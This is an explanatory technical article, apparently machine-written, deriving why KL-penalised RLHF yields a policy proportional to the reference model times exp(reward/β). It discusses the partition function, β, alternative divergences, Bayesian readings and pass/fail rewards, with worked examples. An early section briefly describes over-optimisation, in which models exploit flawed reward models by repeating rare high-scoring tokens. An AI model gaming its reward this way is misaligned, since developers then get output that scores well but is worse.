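# Language-model policies as energy-based models: the partition function, reward as a log-ratio, and the assumptions behind both

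## Language models as policies, and models defined by an energy

Given the text so far, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chat assistant writes an answer by repeatedly drawing the next piece from these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. They then train it using a score for each whole answer, which is high when the answer is correct or when people would like it. The best-known version of this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to how it was before this stage.

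Maximising a score with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has an exact solution. Each outcome gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and dividing that weight by the sum of all the weights gives the outcome's probability. Distributions of this form are familiar from statistical physics, and machine-learning researchers call them energy-based models. The score and the starting model determine the ideal trained model. The trained and starting models also determine the score, but only under conditions that take a few definitions to state.

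### From next-token probabilities to a policy

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a prompt x and a response y, the model supplies a probability for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model assigns probability 0.8 to "Paris" and then 0.9 to the special token that ends a response. The complete answer "Paris" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The ending token counts as part of the response because without it, "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" would not be separate outcomes, and the probabilities of all responses would not add up to one. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about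 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

The letter π stands for policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A language model fits this definition at two scales, with the same probabilities at both. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets up the standard training problem with the whole response as a single action. The developer draws a prompt from a dataset, the model responds once, and the episode ends after one reward.

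Training also needs a fixed policy to compare against, called the reference policy π_ref. It is usually a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage, after developers have taught it to follow instructions. It can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards from comparisons and from checkers

The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. For open-ended requests nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The canonical way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that a rater picks a response with probability equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. With strength written as the exponential of a score, this becomes

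P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

To fit the scores, developers add a small linear layer to a language model so that it outputs one number per response. They then train the combined model, called an explicit reward model, to maximize the probability of the raters' recorded choices. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

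Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference the same. Since raters compare responses to one prompt at a time, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number per response is enough to predict preferences. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits those preferences. Lambert fairly describes the model as an approximation that often works well, and the "true reward" behind a set of preferences may not exist.

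For mathematics and code, a program can often provide a firmer reward than a rater's choice. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training for Tülu 3, a model with a fully open training recipe, ended with a small stage of this kind, on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek used the method at large scale for its reasoning model R1, then added a last stage that combined rewards from such programs on reasoning problems with learned reward models for general requests. The reward behind a recent model can therefore come from different sources for different prompts, and anyone trying to recover it should expect that.

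### Why the objective contains a penalty

The policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which works badly when the score is imperfect. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), give the example of a model trained only to avoid toxic text, which can degenerate into producing a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence. Lambert describes models that repeat rare tokens because the reward model scores them highly. In such a run, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls, which is usually called over-optimisation. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the model's score improves on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

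The standard remedy is to charge for distance from the reference policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A training program can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios.

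The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and training moves the policy to an even split, KL(π‖π_ref) is 1.61 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.64. If training instead eliminates the rarer response, KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.01, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. RLHF normally uses KL(π‖π_ref), which practitioners call the reverse KL. It penalizes a policy heavily for writing what the reference would almost never write, but very little for dropping something the reference rarely wrote.

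With the penalty in place, training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, and over the prompts in the training set. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. At β = 0.1, a response that the policy makes ten times as likely as the reference did costs 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. A large β holds the policy near the reference and a small one lets the reward dominate. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this kind in 2026. He also regards over-optimisation as unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model, so the penalty limits the damage without removing the cause.

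The exact optimum of this objective, derived in the next section, is an energy-based model formed by multiplying the reference policy by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescaling the result to sum to one.

### Energies and the partition function

An ordinary language model builds a distribution out of conditional steps. An energy-based model assigns each complete outcome a single number, its energy, and normalises afterwards. In the conditional form that Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, set out, with a sum in place of their integral because text is discrete,

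p(y|x) = exp(−E(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y exp(−E(x,y))

The total Z(x) is the partition function. The minus sign is a convention from physics that makes low energy mean high probability. Reward has the opposite sign, so a high reward corresponds to a low energy.

If three possible responses have energies 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, Z is 1.50, and their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The response with energy 0 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the one with energy 1, whatever the other responses are, because Z cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities. Adding a constant to all three energies doesn't change the probabilities, since it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor. Adding a constant to all Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change the probabilities either, because a Bradley–Terry comparison is an energy-based model with only two outcomes.

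Z is easy to compute for three responses. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and Z sums over all of them and over responses of every other length. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes the difficulty as "There are too many bad answers!" and calls it the partition function problem.

Ordinary language models avoid that sum by normalising at every token. Each step divides by a sum over the vocabulary, which has 50,000 terms, and Parshakova and colleagues note that normalising each step also normalises the distribution over whole sequences. Sampling then takes one pass from left to right. An energy-based model normalises once, over all complete responses. Its energy can depend on any property of the finished text, such as whether a proof checks or a poem rhymes, so the model is easy to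 specify. But it is hard to sample from, because the right probability for the first token depends on everything that could come after it. Suppose a response is two letters long, and the weights are 1 for aa, 1 for ab, 1 for ba and 5 for bb. A correct sampler must start with b three times in four, because responses starting with b have 6 of the total weight of 8, and computing that 6 requires adding the weights of ba and bb.

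Dai and Du describe the ordinary language model as a network that learns those sums over continuations directly and never computes them. What it gives up is an explicit link to a single energy for the whole text. (Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, established a one-to-one correspondence between the two kinds of model, to which a later section returns.)

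Any language model is energy-based if the energy of a response is defined as −log π(y|x), as in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026). Z is then 1, and the label adds no information about the model. Including a reference policy does not by itself make the label more informative. Dai and Du call a base distribution multiplied by exp(−energy) a residual energy-based model, and they stress that it is exactly as flexible as the plain kind. As long as π_ref gives every response some probability, any policy equals π_ref times the exponential of some function. The substantive claim is that this function is the reward from training divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt.

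The term also has looser uses. LeCun and colleagues call any scalar that scores a configuration of variables an energy, and they do inference by searching for the configuration with the lowest energy, which requires no probabilities and no Z. Newer architectures such as Energy-Based Transformers, which appear in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), train a network to output an energy for how well a text fits its context. The question about RLHF instead concerns ordinary models that write token by token, and what their probabilities mean.

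### Where the idea comes from

The exponential form reached machine learning through the Boltzmann machine, a network of binary units with symmetric connections. Its units switch at random in response to their neighbours, and over time the network visits each overall configuration with probability proportional to exp(−energy). Control theory arrived at the same form separately, when Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 worked on problems that an exponential transformation makes linear. In Todorov's version, the penalty for acting is the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour, which serves as the reference policy. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to work backwards from behaviour to reward. They assumed that trajectories become exponentially more likely as their total reward rises, and looked for the reward that made the recorded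 behaviour most probable. This is the closest precursor to inferring a reward from a language model, although they had only samples of behaviour rather than the probabilities that a language model provides.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended the form to neural networks and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. Their objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and its optimum is an energy-based model over actions. For text, Parshakova and colleagues multiplied an ordinary language model by an exponential of features of the whole sequence, then trained a second ordinary model to match the product. They tested this on synthetic binary strings of length 30 that had to contain a fixed motif. With 500 training strings, the final model produced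 the motif about 280 times as often as the initial one, on average across experiments. In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues extended the approach to constraints on the whole distribution, such as requiring half of all generated texts to mention a woman, which cannot be written as a reward for a single response.

RLHF had meanwhile grown up separately, with Ziegler and colleagues applying the KL penalty to language models in 2019. Korbak and colleagues connected the two lines of work. They proved that maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to one particular energy-based target. (Ziegler's paper mentions that target briefly, without a derivation.)

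The theorem identifies the optimal policy for the objective. Training may produce a different policy, because it runs a finite network for a finite number of steps on a sample of prompts. When does a trained model actually have the form π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where r is the reward its developers used? And if it has that form, at least approximately, can r be recovered from the model's probabilities?

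## Deriving the reweighted policy from the training objective

The answers to both questions depend on the proof of the formula, because a training run that breaks one of the proof's assumptions may not produce a policy of that form. The proof uses a few lines of algebra and one property of the KL divergence.

Fix a single prompt and drop x from the notation. The training objective averages over prompts, but a policy that can take any form can treat each prompt separately, so a solution for one prompt covers them all. Write q for any candidate distribution over responses. The objective is

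J(q) = Σ_y q(y) r(y) − β Σ_y q(y) log[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Both sums are averages under q, so they combine into one, with −β taken outside:

J(q) = −β Σ_y q(y) { log[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator:

J(q) = −β Σ_y q(y) log{ q(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] }

The square bracket now holds a positive weight for each response. These weights needn't sum to one. Call their sum Z, and let π*(y) be the weight of y divided by Z, so that the bracket equals Z π*(y). Taking log Z out of the sum, and using the fact that the q(y) add up to one, gives

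J(q) = β [ log Z − KL(q‖π*) ]

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the identity in this form. It holds for every q, and only the KL term depends on q. That term is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z.

Many papers reach the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the sum of the probabilities at one, and then appeals to strict concavity to show that the solution is the unique maximum. The identity needs no calculus, and it also gives the exact shortfall of every other policy, which is β KL(q‖π*). (Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets this result and several classical ones from the same property,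 that a KL divergence is never negative.)

The shortfall explains why maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to distribution matching, as Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proved. Of any two policies, the one with the higher penalised reward has the smaller KL(q‖π*). This stays true if training can only choose from a restricted set of policies. It also holds for each small step of training, because the gradient of the objective is −β times the gradient of KL(q‖π*), as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. This divergence measures distance from the target and starts out positive, unlike the penalty, which measures distance from the reference policy and starts at zero.

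Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the energy-based form follows from the objective, whether developers optimise it with PPO, GRPO or another method. The algorithm affects how close a training run gets to π*.

### Three responses worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β = 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | Weight | π* |
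|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.847 | 0.350 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.730 | 0.517 |

The weights sum to Z ≈ 5.277, and dividing by Z gives the last column. C becomes about ten times as likely as it was, and A falls to about a fifth of its old probability. B has a factor of 7.39, but dividing by Z leaves its probability only 1.4 times what it was. A response gains probability only if exp(r/β) exceeds Z, or equivalently if its reward exceeds β log Z. Here that threshold is 0.832.

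The expected reward rises from 0.35 under the reference policy to about 1.385 under π*. The KL divergence from the reference is about 1.106, so the KL penalty is 0.5 × 1.106 = 0.553. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward gives 0.832, which equals β log Z, consistent with the identity.

Other policies score lower. Always answering C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.498, for a net of 0.502. An even split among the three responses has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.240, for a net of 0.760. Each policy falls short of 0.832 by half its KL divergence from π*.

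### What the proof assumes

Z must be finite, and Dymetman points out that it always is when the number of possible responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. A length limit guarantees the first condition. Without either condition, Z can be infinite. Suppose that the reference policy assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to one particular response of each length n, and that the reward is one unit per token. For any β below about 1.44, the weights then grow with length and Z is infinite. No optimal policy exists, because a longer response always improves the objective.

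The reference policy must also give some probability to every response the developer wants to see. Where π_ref(y) is zero, π*(y) is zero too, however high the reward, because any policy that gave y a positive probability would incur an infinite penalty. Language models meet this condition in theory, since they compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. But if the reference policy makes one response 10⁵⁰ times less likely than another, then at β = 0.1 the rarer response needs a reward 11.5 units higher for π* to make the two equally likely. If rewards range from 0 to 1, π* will in practice never produce the rarer response.

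π* maximizes the objective over all distributions, with the reward and the reference held fixed. A neural network may be unable to represent π*, in which case the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q‖π*). That policy can differ quite a lot from π*, as a later section explains.

### What β does

The same three responses give these target policies at other values of β:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
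|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.283 | 0.069 | 0.421 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.908 | 2.535 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.000 | 2.993 |

As β grows, π* approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks, the expected reward rises. It can never fall, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*, a standard result that Dymetman uses. The probability of a single response, however, can rise and then fall as β shrinks, because a response gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. B's probability peaks at about 0.40 near β = 0.76, where the average reaches B's reward of 1, and then falls.

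Because Z cancels when comparing two responses, their ratio follows the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use throughout:

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

The first term is the reference policy's preference between the two, and the second is their difference in reward, which a small β magnifies. The terms balance when β equals the difference in reward divided by the opposing difference in log-probability. C overtakes B at β = 1/log 5, or about 0.62. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation with two good regions, one with reward 0.75 and the other with reward 1.0 but a lower reference probability. The rule predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

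β = 0.001 has been described as a common setting. At that value, if the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that response is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under π*. This target distribution has almost no diversity, so a model that keeps giving the same answer after this training may have been trained exactly as specified.

When two responses have equal rewards, the second term vanishes, and their probability ratio is the same as under the reference policy at any β. Suppose a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the reference model writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, so does π*, however low β is.

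As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to the highest-reward responses and rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference approaches the negative log of the reference policy's total probability for those responses, which here is −log 0.05, or about 3.00. If B also had a reward of 2, the limit would be 5/6 for B and 1/6 for C, with a divergence of 1.20. Dymetman notes, however, that when β is exactly zero, every distribution over the tied responses is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer, and the objective does not favour the reference policy's proportions.

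A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because only r/β enters the formula. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the target policy unchanged. Even with rewards fixed at 0 and 1, the β needed for the target policy to be right 90% of the time depends on the reference model. It's about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it's right half the time. Resetting the reference also changes the effective β. If developers train to the optimum, make that policy the new reference, and train to the optimum again with the same reward and β, the result is the same as one round at β/2 from the original reference.

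The formula can also be used to design rewards. A reward of β log[p(y)/π_ref(y)] makes a chosen distribution p the optimum, provided that p and π_ref are both positive for every response. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this with mixtures of Gaussians and describes the reward as a correction to the reference model's log-density. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same algebra to protect diversity. They set a threshold for good responses and use the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. They then raise or lower the other good responses' rewards until π* gives all of them the same probability as the anchor. In the example, with B and C counted as good, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's becomes 1.80. The target is then about 0.16 for A and 0.42 each for B and C. In their experiments on language models and molecule-generating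 models, the method improved both quality and diversity.

### The reference as prior and the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result, and π* is obtained from π_ref in the same way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from it. The identity shows that maximising J minimises this divergence. Statisticians call J(q)/β an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log evidence, log Z, and equals it only at the posterior.

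The reading is literally true when β is 1 and the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the response being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a response sampled from the reference model is inoffensive. The derivation in the paper's appendix assumes rewards of this kind, which are never positive.

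The rewards in the running example break that assumption because they give factors of 7.39 and 54.60, which are too large to be probabilities. Subtracting 2 from every reward fixes this without changing π*, and the factors become 0.018, 0.135 and 1. If a judge sees responses drawn from the reference policy and approves A, B and C with those probabilities, the judge approves about 9.7% of the draws, and the approved responses follow π* exactly.

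The judge is fictional, though, and the approval rate is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 instead gives the same π* with a judge who approves only 1.3% of draws, and neither the rewards nor the policy determines which judge is right. β also has no counterpart in ordinary Bayesian inference. If a judge approves a response with probability p, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p. Using β = 0.5 multiplies it by p², which would be correct after two independent approvals. Developers choose β because it gives good results, usually without counting approvals. For scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r) is proportional to the odds that a response beats some fixed rival, which again is not the probability of any data.

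So in most uses "likelihood" is only a name for a positive factor. Fan more carefully calls π* a generalised Bayes update, or Gibbs posterior, and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Such an update still multiplies and rescales but allows any score in place of a log-likelihood, which accurately describes RLHF. These terms also help readers see that π*(C) = 0.517 is how often the ideal policy writes C, rather than a 52% belief that C is the best answer.

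The Bayesian reading is still useful, mainly because it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. A poor result can come from a reward that misses what people want or from training that stops far from π*, and these problems need different fixes. Someone who has chosen a target can also approximate it without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering, in which a program samples from the reference model and discards unacceptable responses. Fan describes a supervised method that samples responses from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the policy to imitate the weighted sample. This minimises KL(π*‖q), with the arguments in the opposite order from reinforcement learning. With unlimited flexibility, the policy reaches the same π*, but a limited model may end up with a different distribution.

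Under this reading, the KL penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto the top-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect. This purpose is more basic than protecting against a flawed reward.

Korbak and colleagues go further and claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) adds that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF. These are good reasons to think in terms of target distributions. But for the objective in this section, the identity makes the reward-maximisation and distribution-matching descriptions equivalent, so the algebra can't show that either is the correct account of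 RLHF.

The paper also acknowledges that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β and did not yet explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model during RLHF training. Under the formula for π*, the gain in expected reward near the reference policy is approximately √(2 × variance × KL), where the variance is that of the reward under π_ref. This square-root law is exact at any KL divergence if rewards under π_ref are normally distributed. It may help explain the finding, but it describes exact optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured policies in the middle of training.

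### Why the weights are exponential

The exponential comes from the choice of penalty. KL(q‖π_ref) belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member has a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and applies it to the probability ratio u(y) = q(y)/π_ref(y):

D_f(q‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(u(y))

Put this penalty in the objective, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

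r(y) − β f′(u(y)) − λ = 0, so r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, prove this link between reward and ratio for any f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero, with a reference policy that gives every response some probability. For the reverse KL, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1. The reward is therefore β log u plus a constant, and solving for u gives an exponential. An exponential turns the subtraction of λ into division by a common factor, which is why a single Z can normalise the result. For other penalties λ stays inside the inverse function, and someone has to solve for it numerically or by cases. (Wang and colleagues first write the general solution with Z as an outside factor. That version is right only for the reverse KL, and their later one, with λ inside, is the one to use.)

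This table gives the ratio for four penalties, and the optimal policy for the running example at β = 0.5. The penalties have different scales, so the same β doesn't make them equally strict.

| Penalty | f′(u) | Optimal ratio u | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | exp(r/β) / Z | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | β / (λ − r) | 0.17, 0.12, 0.71 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[2u/(1 + u)] | 1 / [2 exp((λ − r)/β) − 1] | 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 |
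| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if negative | 0.46, 0.41, 0.13 |

Some properties still hold when the penalty changes. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because λ absorbs the constant. A higher reward also never means a lower ratio, because f′ is increasing.

A chi-squared penalty can give a response zero probability, a case that *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) includes in its general solution. In the example, the optimal probabilities at β = 0.1 are exactly 0 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.375 for C. From these probabilities, we can infer only that A's reward is at least 0.5 below B's, although the actual gap is 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under a forward KL penalty, the optimum can include a response that the reference policy never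 writes, if that response has a higher reward than any the reference does write. They also prove that following the gradient of the forward-KL objective is not, in general, the same as minimising a forward KL divergence from any fixed target, so the reverse-KL objective's equivalence with distribution matching does not carry over.

Adding an entropy bonus, a common way to encourage varied outputs, also changes the formula. If the objective includes η times the entropy of the policy, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power β/(β + η), times exp(r(y)/(β + η)). The bonus flattens the reference policy and reduces the reward's influence. The log-ratio of the optimum to π_ref then depends on log π_ref(y) as well as the reward.

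Recovering a reward from a policy therefore requires knowing which penalty the developers used. Suppose they used the forward KL in the example, but an analyst assumes the reverse KL and computes β log u. The analyst gets the right order, but finds B ahead of A by 0.34 and C ahead of B by 1.69, when both true gaps are 1. The analyst can't detect the error from the policy, because rewards with those gaps would produce exactly the same policy under a reverse-KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optima under both penalties to examine whether the penalties are interchangeable. For a single finished policy they are, once the rewards are adjusted. The developers' own description of the penalty may also be wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO training may have accidentally estimated the forward KL when its developers meant to use the reverse.

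## Computing, estimating or avoiding the partition function

The formula for π* divides by Z(x), a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, but it is needed to calculate the probability of a single response. Any training method that sets a target probability for each response therefore has to compute Z(x), estimate it, or avoid needing it.

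### What log Z measures

The previous section showed that β log Z is the highest value the penalised objective can reach on a prompt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats the same quantity as a value function, equal to the expected reward under π* minus the KL penalty on π*. It is at least the reference policy's average reward, because the reference policy gets that reward with no penalty, and at most the best available reward, because no policy can average more than that. In the running example, the average reward is 0.35 and the best is 2. β log Z is 0.385 at β = 5, 0.832 at β = 0.5 and 1.700 at β = 0.1.

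The derivatives of log Z describe the rewards that π* earns. Differentiating Z with respect to 1/β multiplies each term of the sum by its reward, and dividing by Z turns the result into an average under π*. Differentiating again gives the variance, as in the previous section:

d log Z / d(1/β) = E[r] under π*

d² log Z / d(1/β)² = Var[r] under π*

Dymetman states both results for any bounded reward. They are standard in physics, where the partition function gives a system's average energy in the same way. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, use the first derivative to define the value of a state. In the example, log Z is 1.5275, 1.6634 and 1.8043 at 1/β = 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, which gives a slope of 1.384 and a curvature of about 0.50. These closely match the mean reward of 1.385 and the variance of 0.502 under π* at β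 = 0.5.

The first formula can also be used in reverse to compute log Z, which is the area under the curve of expected reward against 1/β, starting from 1/β = 0. The expected rewards at 1/β = 0, 0.2, 1 and 2 are 0.35, 0.421, 0.811 and 1.385. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 1.668, compared with the true log Z of 1.663 at 1/β = 2. Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. For a language model, it requires samples from the optimal policy at each intermediate β, and finding such policies is the purpose of training.

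### Why nobody adds up the terms

Blondel and colleagues note that the number of terms in Z grows exponentially with sequence length, and so does the computation needed to add them up. If a model's weights split into pieces that each involve a few neighbouring tokens, a program can shorten the sum by merging all the prefixes that end in the same few tokens and keeping one running total for each group. But a modern language model's next-token probabilities depend on the entire text so far, so no two prefixes can be merged safely.

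Approximating Z can be hard too, even with a length limit. Suppose a response is a string of n bits, the reference policy picks each bit at random, and the reward is 1 if the string solves a particular logic puzzle and 0 otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, Z is exactly 1. If it has at least one and β is below 1/n, Z exceeds 1 by roughly (e/2)ⁿ or more. We could therefore use a rough estimate of Z to tell whether a long puzzle has a solution, a problem believed to be intractable in the worst case. Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, cite a general result of this kind. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no randomised algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in time polynomial in the maximum length.

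Their own theorems concern models with no length limit, where the situation is worse. They give every binary string of length n a weight of 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, and these weights add up to exactly 1. They then pick a computer program and add a bonus k to the weight of one string, the complete record of that program running until it stops. Such a record is easy to check step by step, so the weight of any string is easy to compute. Z is 1 + k if the program stops and 1 if it runs forever. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can compute Z for every model of this form. Lin and McCarthy also prove that no randomised algorithm that always finishes can, with probability above two thirds, estimate Z to within a fixed factor for all such models. Adding up the weights of longer and longer strings converges to Z, but there is no general way to tell how close the running total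 is.

This result doesn't rule out computing Z in RLHF when the reward has an upper limit. The weights 1/3ⁿ⁺¹ are the probabilities of a very simple language model that at each step writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability one third. With that model as the reference policy, the bonus corresponds to a reward of β log(1 + k·3ⁿ⁺¹), which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record and so has no upper limit. Lin and McCarthy also prove that Z is computable whenever no string's weight exceeds its probability under some ordinary language model. If the reward never exceeds R, dividing every weight by exp(R/β) meets that condition. A program can then add up the original weights in order of response length until the remaining responses have only a small total probability ε under the reference policy. Those responses add at most ε exp(R/β) to Z, so Z is computable in principle,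 though it would take far too much computation in practice.

The reference policy matters here because its probabilities sum to one. Rahme and Adams work without one, so each trajectory adds its full exponentiated reward to Z, and the number of trajectories grows with length. To guarantee a finite Z, they penalize each step by more than the logarithm of the number of available actions. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 10.8 per token, with the reward already divided by β.

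### A closed form for pass/fail rewards

The sum collapses when a checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the probability that a response from the reference policy passes. The failures contribute 1 − p to Z, and the passes contribute p exp(1/β), so

Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

Dividing the passing part by Z gives the success rate s of the target policy:

s = p exp(1/β) / [1 − p + p exp(1/β)]

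In terms of odds, this is

s/(1 − s) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), whatever they were at the start. Solving for β gives the value needed for a chosen success rate:

β = 1 / { log[s/(1 − s)] − log[p/(1 − p)] }

For the 90% target in the previous section, the first logarithm is log 9, or 2.197. The second is −2.197 when p = 0.1 and zero when p = 0.5. Dymetman's two values of β are therefore 1/4.394, or about 0.23, and 1/2.197, or about 0.45. If the reference policy already succeeds 90% of the time, the required β is infinite because the policy needs no change.

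Developers usually set one β for a whole training set, but p varies widely from prompt to prompt. The table gives the target success rate at two values of β. The last column gives −log p, the limit of the KL divergence of π* from the reference as β goes to zero.

| p | s at β = 0.5 | s at β = 0.1 | Limiting KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000007 | 0.022 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.957 | 6.9 |
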